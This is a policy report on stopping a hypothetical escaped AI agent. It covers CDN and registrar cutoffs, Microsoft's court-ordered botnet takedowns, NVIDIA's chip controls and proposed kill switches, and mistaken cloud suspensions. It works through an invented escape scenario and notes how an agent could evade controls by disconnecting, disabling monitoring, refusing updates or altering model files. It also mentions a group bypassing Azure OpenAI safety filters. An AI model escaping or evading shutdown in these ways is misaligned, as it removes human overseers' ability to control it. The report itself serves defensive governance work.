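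The forum's quick moves suggest that a CDN should not act alone unless it has to. It can usually see which server it fetches content from, so it could tell the hosting company and the investigators where the agent's server is before cutting the agent off. If the host, the registrar and the cloud company then acted within minutes of each other, the agent would have much less time to use a replacement. An agent that can write software could also build its own defenses, as Moon did, and probably faster.

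Much of Cloudflare's reluctance to remove the sites came from not wanting to decide which opinions could stay online or give governments an argument for silencing their critics. Cutting off a server that passes instructions between copies of an AI agent raises less of this concern, because the server publishes no opinions. But a government could still falsely describe a dissident group's website as an AI agent's server and demand that providers cut it off too.

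Kiwi Farms also had a human operator who could start again after losing every server, and thousands of people who wanted it back. The agent in the invented case exists only on computers, so stopping every machine that holds a copy would end the emergency. A CDN can't do that, though it may have the address of one of those machines.

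## How Microsoft uses civil courts to disable hostile infrastructure

Microsoft has used civil lawsuits against malicious networks since 2010. Its Digital Crimes Unit, a team of technical, legal and business experts set up in 2008, sues the people behind the networks and asks judges to order other companies to disable them. The unit has filed around 40 cases, according to Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026).

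Microsoft can close accounts on its own cloud without a court order. It goes to court because the people it is pursuing also use servers and domain names from other companies, which may be unwilling to cut off a paying customer based only on Microsoft's claims.

### From evidence to a permanent order

A June 2026 case involving two malware programs, Amadey and StealC, shows the usual steps. Amadey gets attackers into computers, and StealC steals passwords from them. Microsoft's investigators first worked out which servers and domain names the two programs needed. They used AI tools to analyze the code and found that separate criminals had developed the programs but relied on the same infrastructure.

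Microsoft then sued in a federal court in Florida. It did not know who the criminals were, so it named them as "John Does 1–5", placeholders that US courts accept while a plaintiff tries to identify the defendants. Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026), a public list of the court papers, dates the complaint June 10. The same day, Microsoft asked the court to seal the case so that the defendants would not learn of it and move their servers. It also asked for early discovery, the power to demand records from others that can help identify the defendants.

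The main request was for a temporary restraining order, a short-term order that a judge can grant before hearing from the other side. Under the US federal rules, a plaintiff who wants one without notifying the defendant must show that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before the defendant could be heard, and the plaintiff's lawyer must explain why the court should not require notice. The order lasts at most 14 days unless the court extends it or the defendant agrees to a longer period. In the Amadey-StealC case, the judge granted it on June 11, one day after the complaint.

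Microsoft next serves the order on the companies that can carry it out, with instructions that vary by case. In 2021 a Virginia court told registrars to put a list of deceptive domain names on client hold and block their transfer (JURIST's *Microsoft obtains federal court order to disable malicious homoglyph domains*, 2021). When Microsoft sued Storm-1152, a group that sold fake Microsoft accounts, a court instead ordered the registries for .com and .me to reregister the group's names (American Banker's *Court orders shutdown of websites said to target Microsoft, aid hackers*).

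Once Microsoft controls a domain name, it can sinkhole the domain by redirecting its traffic to Microsoft's own servers. Microsoft then passes the infected computers' IP addresses to internet providers and national response teams so that they can warn the owners. Microsoft's *DCU Overview 2019* (2019) counts 19 operations against malware from 2010 onward and claims they freed more than 500 million devices.

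Once the criminals no longer control the domain names, Microsoft asks the court to unseal the case and publishes the papers online. Publication also serves as notice to the Does, who have 21 days to respond. The court can then grant a preliminary injunction, as the Florida court did on July 7, which keeps the restrictions in force while the lawsuit continues. If nobody responds, Microsoft can ask for a default judgment and a permanent injunction. This last step may be slow. In *Microsoft Corp. v. John Does 1-2* (2021), the US District Court for the Eastern District of New York granted a preliminary injunction on March 31, 2020 and made it permanent on September 20, 2021.

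Criminals often register new domain names after losing the old ones. Sometimes the court appoints a monitor to oversee the case, who allows Microsoft to deal with the new ones without starting a new case. A monitor did this for more than three years in a case against Nickel, a hacking group based in China, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*.

### The legal claims

A court can't grant an injunction just because a network is dangerous. Microsoft has to show that the defendants probably broke a law that gives it a right to sue. A restraining order from July 2020, in US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause re Preliminary Injunction* (2020), lists three claims that recur in these cases:

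- The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing computers without authorization. It is mainly a criminal law, but victims who suffer enough loss can also sue.
- The Lanham Act protects trademarks. Criminals often put Microsoft's name or logo on fake login pages, which lets Microsoft sue even if they never touch its computers.
- Trespass to chattels is an old common-law claim for interfering with someone else's movable property. Courts have applied it to computers, because malware or a flood of unwanted traffic can make a machine less useful to its owner.

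Microsoft now often adds a claim to its lawsuits under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), which Congress wrote to fight organized crime. A RICO claim lets Microsoft treat several groups as one enterprise, as it did with the people behind Amadey and StealC.

These claims all depend on an injury to the plaintiff. One criticism of the method is therefore that a private company decides where to enforce the law and naturally starts with threats to its own customers and brand. A network that attacked only users of another company's products might be just as harmful and give Microsoft no grounds to sue.

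### Why the order protects companies that comply

A registrar that suspends a domain name on its own judgment takes the risk of being wrong. If a court orders the suspension, the registrar is complying with the law, which its standard terms usually allow. The customer can still ask the court to change the order, but would struggle to blame the registrar for obeying it. The federal rules also normally require the plaintiff to provide security, which can compensate a defendant if the order turns out to be wrong.

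Registries and registrars are usually not defendants, so Microsoft has relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts require people or companies outside a case to help carry out the court's orders. A company that ignores such an order can be punished for contempt of court.

A court order protects a company only for the actions it covers, so a company that suspends domain names beyond it has to rely on its contracts or on the statutory immunities covered in a later section. In September 2026, Cloudflare acted both within and beyond an order that Microsoft obtained against EvilTokens, a criminal service that used an AI chatbot to read victims' email and plan fraud. Microsoft and its partners seized 50 websites and disabled more than 150 other domains, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft disrupts EvilTokens phishing service that gave criminals access to 12,000 inboxes*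 (2026). Cloudflare also searched its own network for the service's customers, blocked hundreds of domains and put up warning pages on sites that nobody could legally seize, according to ITPro's *Microsoft takes down ‘EvilTokens’ hacker service that used AI*.

### Waledac, 2010

Waledac was a botnet that sent spam. On February 22, 2010, Microsoft sued 27 John Does in federal court in Virginia, where Verisign, the .com registry, is based. The judge granted a restraining order the same day. It covered 277 domain names that the botnet used, and Verisign took them out of service.

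Waledac's computers could also pass instructions directly to each other, so taking away its domain names would not have been enough. Microsoft and outside researchers disrupted these connections at the same time. About three days into the operation, Microsoft reported that it had cut off most of the infected computers from their controllers. The malware was still on the computers, and their owners had to remove it.

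Later that year the court gave Microsoft permanent ownership of nearly all the names. The case set the pattern for later ones, in which Microsoft filed a sealed complaint against unknown people, obtained an order without notice to them, and timed a technical operation to coincide with the order.

### No-IP, 2014

The next case went badly because Microsoft took over domain names that many innocent people were using. No-IP, a service run by the Nevada company Vitalwerks, let customers give a fixed name to a computer whose numerical address kept changing. People used it to reach home cameras and small servers, but criminals also used it to control malware. Each customer had a subdomain under one of No-IP's domain names.

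Microsoft filed its case in Nevada on June 19, 2014, against Vitalwerks, many unidentified defendants, and two men it accused of creating the malware. The court granted a restraining order on June 26 without hearing from Vitalwerks, and the order took effect on June 30. It put Microsoft in charge of answering DNS lookups for 23 No-IP domains. Microsoft planned to block about 18,000 malicious subdomains and let everything else through.

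Microsoft's servers could not handle the traffic to No-IP's domains. No-IP said about four million sites belonging to 1.8 million customers went offline. Microsoft blamed a technical error, expressed regret and said on July 1 that it had restored service, though No-IP said many customers were still having trouble. Microsoft returned the domains within days. In a settlement on July 9, it accepted that Vitalwerks, No-IP's operator, had not knowingly been involved with the malware.

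No-IP complained that Microsoft had never contacted it and said it would have blocked the malicious subdomains if asked. Microsoft kept its plans secret because it thought the criminals would move if warned. That is a good argument against notifying an anonymous botnet operator, but a weaker one against calling the abuse team of a known US company. If No-IP had been at the hearing, it could have told the judge how much traffic its domains carried.

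When all the defendants are anonymous, the judge sees only Microsoft's evidence, and that evidence may never be challenged if the defendants don't appear in court. Microsoft publishes the court papers with its lawyer's contact details, so the owner of a wrongly listed domain name can object, but only after losing the name.

### Storm-2139, 2024 to 2025

Storm-2139 is Microsoft's name for a group that sold access to other people's AI services. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the group used stolen API keys, codes that let a program use a paid service on a customer's account. Its software sent requests through intermediate servers to Azure OpenAI Service, Microsoft's service for using OpenAI's models, and bypassed the safety filters. Users made thousands of harmful images, including nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

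On December 19, 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified defendants in Virginia (Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024)). The court granted a restraining order and then a preliminary injunction, which let Microsoft seize a website that the defendants depended on. Microsoft announced the seizure on January 10, 2025, 22 days after filing suit.

Steven Masada, who leads the Digital Crimes Unit, explained in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that Microsoft had by then already revoked the group's access and strengthened its safeguards. The order therefore did little to stop the abuse of Microsoft's own service. It mainly helped Microsoft take away the website and collect evidence about who was running the scheme and how they made money.

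On February 27, ten weeks after filing, Microsoft named four defendants, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* describes how members of the network blamed each other after the court unsealed the case, and some posted personal information about the company's lawyers. Microsoft took this as a sign that lawsuits deter criminals. The reactions are evidence that the case frightened some members, but not that they stopped.

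Microsoft also had to explain why a Virginia court had power over people in other countries. It argued that they had chosen domain names ending in .org and .net, whose registries are in Reston, Virginia, and had copied images to an AWS machine in the state. The argument about registries would also apply to a .com name.

Microsoft responds to the charge that it practices private law enforcement partly by saying that it works with the authorities. In the Storm-2139 case, it dropped its claims against a person in Illinois to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, and said it was preparing to refer others to the police. Some of its cases have been followed by arrests, including two in London on September 11, 2026, in connection with EvilTokens.

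### YAM Store, October 2026

On October 14, 2026, Microsoft announced an action against YAM Store, a marketplace for fraudulent Microsoft and Google accounts, and two phishing kits, CoGUI and Iron Man. A phishing kit is a ready-made package of fake messages and websites for stealing passwords. Since January the three services had enabled more than 750 million messages to Microsoft customers, according to Greig's *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals* (2026).

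The work took most of a year. Japan's police warned Microsoft about fraudulent messages in late 2025, and by May 2026 an investigator had traced many copies of CoGUI to YAM Store, according to OKDiario's *Más de 1.000 millones de mensajes falsos desde enero* (2026), which cites his sworn statement to a federal court in Florida. The seizures came five months later. Microsoft had to identify thousands of accounts, which looked like ordinary customers because the sellers had bought real organizations' expired domain names and rebuilt their websites.

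Many copies of CoGUI ran on Azure, so Microsoft was both the plaintiff and one of the providers. It disabled more than 20,000 accounts itself and used the court order to seize and redirect domain names. It also blocked more than 100,000 domains used for impersonation. If even 1 percent of those were blocked by mistake, the action would have harmed the owners of about 1,000 legitimate domains.

The police had asked for help, and Health-ISAC, a nonprofit that shares security information among healthcare organizations, joined the lawsuit. This weakens the objection that Microsoft was acting only for itself. But Microsoft chose which domains to list, and the judge had to rely largely on Microsoft's investigation.

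### Who is the defendant when no human directs the agent?

The US cloud company in the invented case could ask a Virginia court to order Verisign to disable the agent's .com name. It could file in the right court and describe the danger, but it would have trouble naming a defendant.

An AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't be a defendant. The cloud company could in good faith sue a "John Doe", a person or organization whose name it does not yet know, if it suspected that somebody had stolen the agent and was running it, or that human helpers were paying the agent's bills. If the developer had already shown that nobody was directing the agent, there might be no such person or organization to sue.

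The company could sue the developer instead. The developer would probably cooperate, and a court might then use the All Writs Act to order the registry to help. But the claims that work against criminals would be hard to use against the developer, because computer fraud and trespass to chattels generally require intent, and the developer did not intend its agent to escape. Trademark law would help only if the agent had used a company's brand to deceive people.

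US law allows some lawsuits against property instead of a person. A trademark owner who can't find or sue the owner of a deceptive domain name can sue the name itself, in the district where the registry is. This would work against an AI agent only if its domain name resembled a trademark, and a careful agent could choose a meaningless name. A similar procedure for domain names that AI systems use without human direction would avoid the trademark requirement, but Congress would have to create it.

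The cloud company's own claim might also be weak, because an agent that has paid its bills and attacked nobody has not obviously injured the company. A university whose computers the agent had broken into would have a better case, but it may not have lawyers ready to file one at short notice.

### Is a court order fast enough?

Judges can act quickly. Microsoft got its restraining order on the day it filed in the Waledac case, a day after filing against Amadey and StealC, and a week after filing in the No-IP case. The investigation before filing usually takes far longer. In an AI emergency, lawyers would have to turn incomplete evidence into a complaint and a sworn technical statement within hours.

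Even a same-day court order would be too slow to stop the agent from copying itself to another company's servers, and cached DNS records could keep the old .com name working on some computers for about two more days. The cloud company can stop the GPUs in minutes under its contract, so it would have little reason to wait for a court order.

A court order would be more useful after that first response. It could compel a reluctant CDN or registrar to act, stop the agent from moving its domain name to another registrar, redirect the name so that investigators could find other copies of the agent, and preserve evidence held by another company. In a case against Fox Tempest, a group that disguised malware as trustworthy software, a New York court issued a restraining order on May 8, 2026 and an injunction on May 22. The order required GoDaddy and the hosting company Cloudzy to keep the defendants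 from controlling a domain name. The court noted that Microsoft had revoked more than 200 of the group's software certificates in October 2025 without stopping it, which supported the need to seize the name and preserve the virtual machines at Cloudzy (internetcases' *Computer Crime*).

A US order may not be enough if the agent moves to a foreign company's servers. RedVDS, a service that rented cheap virtual computers to criminals, used a British hosting company, so in January 2026 Microsoft got separate orders in Florida and the United Kingdom. The UK case was the Digital Crimes Unit's first civil action outside the United States, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft DCU uses UK courts to hunt down cyber criminals*. Prosecutors in Frankfurt helped, and German and other European police seized servers, according to Euronews (2026). In the invented case, the Frankfurt machines belong to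 a US company, which could switch them off itself. Shutting down a copy of the agent on a German company's servers would require that company's cooperation or action by the German authorities.

RedVDS also let its customers create sub-users and assign them servers to manage, and it kept no activity logs, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Legal Action Disrupts RedVDS Cybercrime Infrastructure Used for Online Fraud* (2026). An order against such a service would cut off everyone on it, and investigators could not easily tell the users apart. In the invented case, the reseller is a legitimate business, and the hospital-software firm depends on the reseller's account. A judge should therefore hear from the reseller before ordering the whole account closed, even if that takes a few hours, because the cloud company can block the agent's machines in the meantime.

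## What chip makers can still control after a sale

Suspensions and court orders work best against people who rent their computers. If an AI agent ran on machines that a human helper had bought, no cloud company could cut it off, and the chip maker might be the only supplier still in contact with the owner. NVIDIA, the US company that designs most of the world's AI chips, can withdraw updates, services and repairs after a sale, but it says it cannot switch off a chip remotely. Researchers and lawmakers have proposed mechanisms that would give chip makers or governments more control, but apart from software that estimates a chip's location, these are mostly still designs.

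### What a chip maker can withdraw today

The table describes a customer that owns its NVIDIA GPUs. An offline cluster is a group of GPUs with no connection to the internet.

| What NVIDIA supplies | What withdrawal would stop | How soon | Would an offline cluster notice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware and driver updates | Security fixes and support for new programs | Over months, as other software moves on | No |
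| Software that needs a license server | The licensed features only | When the current licenses run out | Only when the licenses on its own server expire |
| Remote attestation | Proof that a GPU is genuine and unaltered | At the next check | No, unless its own software demands the proof |
| Cloud services | Monitoring, downloads and machines rented from NVIDIA | Within minutes | No |
| Spare parts and support | Replacement of failed hardware | Over months or years | Yes, gradually |

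Firmware is the low-level software inside a chip. NVIDIA signs its firmware with a secret key, and its recent chips will not load firmware without a valid signature. NVIDIA therefore controls every change to that firmware, but a chip that is never updated keeps running the version it has.

A driver can also restrict a chip. In 2021 NVIDIA sold a graphics card, the RTX 3060, with a driver that roughly halved the card's speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks the company accidentally published another driver that removed the limit. NVIDIA could in principle write an update that stopped a data-center GPU, but the owner would have to install it, and an agent in control of its own machines would have no reason to do so.

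NVIDIA's license servers control only some of its software, such as the program that divides one GPU among several virtual machines. Each virtual machine borrows a license for a limited time and slows down if it can't renew the license. Customers can run the license server themselves, so even an offline cluster can use this software until the subscription ends. The basic driver and CUDA, the programming tools behind most AI software, need no license server, so an AI agent could run its model without the licensed features.

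In remote attestation, a chip proves its identity and condition to a verifier. In NVIDIA's description, a program collects measurements of the GPU's firmware and settings, and the GPU signs them with a key that traces back to NVIDIA. NVIDIA's verification service then compares the measurements with expected values and returns a pass or fail. Intel offers a combined check of a protected virtual machine and the NVIDIA H100 or B200 GPUs attached to it (Intel, 2026).

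A GPU that fails attestation still works. A hospital that sends patient records only to verified machines would stop sending them to that GPU, but an escaped agent could keep using it. Attestation checks the GPU's firmware and settings, not the customer's program, so the agent's 200 GPUs in the invented case would pass.

NVIDIA has more control over machines it runs itself. Its cloud service, DGX Cloud, has hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and NVIDIA could stop a workload there as any other cloud company could on its own servers.

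Withdrawing repairs takes much longer to have an effect. If 5 percent of an owner's GPUs failed each year and nobody replaced them, an owner of 200 would still have about 155 after five years. Withdrawing support has more effect on machines that need regular servicing. An early version of the Match Act, a US bill on chip-making equipment, would have barred staff at companies such as the Dutch firm ASML from servicing certain machines the companies had already sold. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that lawmakers have since softened this to a requirement for US permission.

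None of this would stop the agent in the hypothetical case within hours. NVIDIA could probably help most by advising the cloud company's engineers, or by using serial numbers to identify which customer bought a particular GPU.

### NVIDIA's rejection of kill switches

China's government has accused NVIDIA of having far more control than this. At the end of July 2025, its cyber regulator met with the company about the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. According to a news report quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said US AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips had location tracking and could be shut down remotely. The regulator apparently published no technical evidence.

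NVIDIA answered within a week. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the company published its statement in English and Chinese. David Reber Jr., NVIDIA's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, wrote the statement, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025).

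NVIDIA's statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* denies that the company's GPUs have any of these features and argues that they never should. Reber called a built-in kill switch "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. He also cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption chip that gave officials a way to read the messages it protected. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and that access made users distrust the system. Reber accepted remote features such as "find my phone" because they are optional software under the user's control.

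Outsiders can't easily confirm the denial because NVIDIA does not publish most of its firmware, though no researcher appears to have demonstrated a kill switch. The denial also leaves open the possibility that NVIDIA could restrict a chip through a signed update that its owner chose to install.

### Software that locates chips

In December 2025, four months after that statement, NVIDIA announced a monitoring service for data-center GPUs, now called Fleet Intelligence. NVIDIA described it as optional software that customers install themselves and that cannot change how a GPU works. A small program on each computer sends readings on power, temperature, errors and configuration to NVIDIA's cloud service. The program's code is public, so customers can see what it collects. It can also run daily attestation on GPUs from the two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin.

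The software estimates a GPU's location from these readings and network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) says location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). An error of that size matters little when checking whether somebody has smuggled a GPU from Malaysia to China, but it is too large to tell investigators which of several data centers in Frankfurt holds a GPU.

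NVIDIA has since begun to require the software in some cases. Cloud companies in Southeast Asia now have to enroll to become official NVIDIA partners, which brings preferred access to scarce chips, according to a Bloomberg report that Tom's Hardware summarizes. On November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence so that they can verify the identity and location of their GPUs for audits by the US export-control agency. It also promised to keep inspecting customers' sites after shipment.

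The software then covered more than 100,000 GPUs, a small fraction of the millions that NVIDIA has sold. NVIDIA gave no start date for the new requirement and has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or penalize companies that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Its most obvious penalty would be to refuse new orders. That could seriously threaten a cloud company that wants to grow, but it would not affect the GPUs the company already has.

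In its 2025 statement, NVIDIA defended monitoring software by saying that customers know about it and consent to it. A neocloud has much less choice if it must install the software to keep buying GPUs. But the software only reads data, so the new rule does not break the promise about kill switches.

The requirement would not cover the machines in the invented case, because the cloud company there is American. Even if it did, the GPUs would be where their owner had said they were. An agent with full control of a computer might also turn off the monitoring program. The missing readings might alert the owner, but the owner would probably suspect a fault first.

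### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress wants to make some form of location checking compulsory for exported AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 (U.S. Senate, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Committees and negotiators have since weakened it, as the June 28, 2026 version shows (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House amendment, June 2026 |
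|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Location verification on exported advanced chips | Any mechanism that reliably shows whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip, such as site audits, company attestations or location pings |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Study of stronger mechanisms | Due in one year; includes ways to check workloads and to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips | Due in two years; names neither, but allows "any other method" that prevents unauthorized use |
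| Adoption of stronger mechanisms that the Commerce Department considers appropriate | Required within two years of the study | Optional within two years of the study |
| Kill switches | Not mentioned | No instruction to require them |
| Exemptions | None | Commerce may waive the rules if they place an undue burden on US competitiveness |

Under the House amendment, the act could not be read as ordering the Commerce Department to require kill switches, or location checks that need physical changes to chips. Commerce would keep its other powers under export law, and a chip maker could still add a kill switch voluntarily. The amendment does not apply to chips in the United States, or to chips that are neither designed nor marketed for AI data centers.

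The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that carrying out the bill would cost the government about $12 million through 2031, not including costs to companies.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who cosponsored the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account. He said NVIDIA's representatives had privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this", but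 never put it in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine. NVIDIA's decision in late November to require location-checking software abroad makes Foster's account more believable.

In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to put the act into the annual defense bill, according to Eastland. They had not released the final text, and neither house had passed the bill. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for decades, so the act will probably become law, although its details could change.

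If the act passes in December 2026 with the deadlines in the June text, Commerce would have until December 2027 to require a first mechanism, and stronger ones might not be mandatory until late 2030. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described non-expert, argues that the deadlines are too long given how fast AI is developing. She adds that "periodic" inspections are a weak check, because an owner who knows when auditors are coming can move the chips first. The June text also uses "periodic," so her objection would still apply.

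### Mechanisms that researchers and lawmakers have proposed

**Location verification.** The ping-based version in the House amendment relies on a trusted server at a known place. The server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

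If a chip answers a server in Frankfurt within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometers away and can't be in China. Signals in optical fiber travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum, so the real distance is probably shorter. The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but making it seem nearer is much harder, because the owner would have to extract the signing key and use it on a machine close to the server.

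NVIDIA's software already estimates a chip's location from network delays. Extending such checks to most exported chips would require setting up enough trusted servers and protecting the keys in the chips. The checks also need a connection, so a chip in an offline cluster would not respond. The missing response might prompt an inspection, but the chip would keep working in the meantime.

Under a proposal called **offline licensing**, a chip works only while it has a valid license. A regulator or chip maker signs a license for one chip and a fixed amount of use, and the owner loads it onto the chip, from a memory stick if necessary. The chip checks the signature, counts its own use and stops when the license runs out. Counting use is safer than checking the date, because an owner could set an offline computer's clock back.

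Of the three proposals, only expiring licenses would stop an offline cluster without anyone having to find it, because a chip stops when nobody renews its license. James Petrie, an AI governance researcher, published a design in 2024 that chip makers could deliver as a firmware update. He thought existing chips might support it within a year if they had certain common security features. Public documents suggested that NVIDIA's H100 already had them. He acknowledged that an owner with physical access and expensive equipment might defeat the design. No large AI chip maker appears to have adopted it, and an owner could refuse the update.

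Offline licensing would be slow in an emergency. If each license covered 30 days of continuous use and renewal dates were spread evenly, half the chips in a group would still be running 15 days after the licensor stopped renewing their licenses. One-day licenses would stop them much sooner, but an outage of the licensing service lasting more than a day would then stop every customer's chips. The licensor would also have to know which chips to refuse. In the invented case, the cloud company owns the GPUs and would routinely renew their licenses unless somebody had already traced the agent to those 200 GPUs.

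**Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees.** Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple proposed this more ambitious idea in 2025. A secure processor beside the AI chip would inspect the instructions and data going in and out, and block work that broke a set of rules. A protective casing would disable the device if it detected an attempt to open it. Governments might, for example, agree on a rule limiting the size of AI training runs. The rules could be changed over time, and changes might need approval from several parties so that no single government or company controlled the chips.

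Enforcing usage rules on the chip itself would require new hardware, which no chip maker appears to sell. It would also require a rule that covers the dangerous activity. A cap on training would be fairly easy to specify, but it would not stop an escaped agent that only runs its own model. The chip could block a specific model if it could recognize the model's files, though the agent might alter them slightly to avoid a match.

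### The case against a remote shutdown

Makers of farm machinery already sell equipment that can be disabled remotely. In May 2022, CNN reported that Russian troops had taken nearly $5 million worth of machines from a John Deere dealership in occupied Melitopol, Ukraine, and moved some of them more than 1,000 kilometers to Chechnya. The thieves then found that the harvesters had been locked remotely. They were reportedly looking for someone who could bypass the lock, and could still have sold the machines for parts.

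The lock worked because the harvesters could still receive a signal after the theft. An AI agent that expected a shutdown command could disconnect its machines if it did not need the internet for anything else. Physical access also weakens such locks. Later in 2022, a security researcher known as Sick Codes showed how he had taken control of a John Deere tractor's console by working on its circuit board.

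Critics worry more about attackers using the feature themselves. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that a security mechanism could let attackers disable chips entirely, and could reveal the location of chips in sensitive government and military systems. The group was responding to the Senate bill, which includes a study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips. The June 2026 text partly meets the objection by exempting chips in the United States, but a company that makes one model for all markets might build the same feature into every chip.

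NVIDIA already has a key for signing its chips' firmware. A thief who stole it could write harmful firmware that the chips would accept, but would still have to get it onto each owner's machines. A remote shutdown command would remove that step. One stolen key, or one mistaken command, could then stop thousands of customers' GPUs at once, including those that run hospital software. Requiring several organizations to approve each command would reduce this risk but slow the response to an emergency.

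NVIDIA's 2025 statement lists CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars among the systems that use its GPUs. Those uses are a good reason not to put a kill switch in every chip, but a weaker objection to the proposals in Congress, which concern data-center chips.

The other main argument is that buyers may go elsewhere if they believe a US company or government can switch off their computers. China's questions about the H20 show that suspicion of such a feature can cause trouble whether or not it exists. But sales figures are poor evidence of how buyers react, because US export limits have also cut NVIDIA's sales in China. NVIDIA has told investors to expect no revenue there, though it made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months ending in October 2026, according to Eastland.

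Some sellers outside China seem willing to accept monitoring if it gets them chips. Richard Rudometkin is a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an NVIDIA reseller with customers in Malaysia. He told Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) that his company would install Fleet Intelligence if that helped it win approval for sales. He also worried that the new US export rules were "vilifying an entire region". Fleet Intelligence can only report on a GPU, and customers might be less willing to accept a feature that could turn the GPU off.

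## What a provider risks when it suspends the wrong customer

A provider that suspends the wrong customer may not be able to restore service quickly, even if it corrects the mistake at once. Google Cloud's suspension of Railway caused an outage that lasted most of a night. The customer may want compensation, and the threat of a lawsuit might make a provider hesitate in an AI emergency.

### Google Cloud's suspension of Railway

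Railway runs applications and databases for about three million users, on its own machines and on machines it rents from Google Cloud and AWS. On May 19, 2026, Google Cloud suspended Railway's main account as part of an automated action against many accounts. According to Railway's own *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), Google Cloud did not contact customers individually beforehand.

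| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 19, 22:10 | Railway's monitoring detected failures |
| 22:19 | Staff found that Google had suspended the account |
| 22:29 | Google restored access to the account, but the machines were still off |
| 22:35 | Customers' programs on AWS and on Railway's own machines started to become unreachable |
| 23:54 | All of Railway's disks on Google Cloud were ready |
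| May 20, 01:38 | Railway's network was carrying traffic again |
| 04:00 | Railway's dashboard and login were working |
| 07:58 | Railway declared the incident resolved |

Khanduri and De Arkland date the suspension to 22:20, ten minutes after the first failures, so at least one of the times must be wrong. Either way, Google reversed the mistaken suspension within about 20 minutes, but Railway needed another nine and a half hours to recover fully.

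Getting its account back gave Railway control of its machines but did not turn them on. The suspension had stopped the virtual machines, made the disks inaccessible and disabled the network, and each had to be recovered separately. The disks were ready before midnight, but Railway could do little until Google's network came back about an hour and a half later. It then held back customers' new software releases so that the backlog would not overload its systems. GitHub, where many developers keep their code, received so many requests from Railway at once that it began limiting them, which blocked some users from logging in. Other customers could have similar trouble, since Google warns that they may have to restart services by hand after it suspends a billing account.

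Railway's workloads outside Google Cloud became unreachable because of its network design. The servers that receive visitors' requests got the location of each customer's program from a central system on Google Cloud and kept a temporary copy. When the copies expired, the servers could no longer direct visitors to programs on AWS and on Railway's own machines, although those programs were still running. Railway accepted responsibility for the design and said it would remove the dependency.

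Customers could not download their database backups during the outage because doing so required Railway's dashboard or API, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage*. One customer hurriedly moved to Microsoft's cloud. In the invented case, a similar mistake could leave hospitals without their software all night even if the cloud company corrected it in minutes.

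Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ published its article. TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026) reports, without naming a source, that Google had detected a surge of abuse across many accounts, particularly cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users. This conflicts with Railway's version of events, and outsiders can't tell which is right.

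### Other customers cut off by mistake

In June 2018, Google Cloud's automated fraud checks shut down a system that monitored hundreds of wind turbines and scores of solar plants in eight countries. The anonymous customer had three business days to resolve the problem before Google would delete the project, according to 9to5Google's *Google Cloud establishes new polices to prevent & delay suspensions, increasing support* (2018). Tech Monitor reported that Google said it reinstated the account in less than an hour.

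Google then promised to stop automatic fraud suspensions for established customers who pay offline, for example by invoice. Customers who pay online would get five days to fix a problem, and others would get a second review by a human, according to The Register's *Google Cloud Platform reins in bot-driven account suspensions* (2018). Because these promises covered suspected fraud, they might not have protected Railway if Google was looking for other kinds of abuse in 2026.

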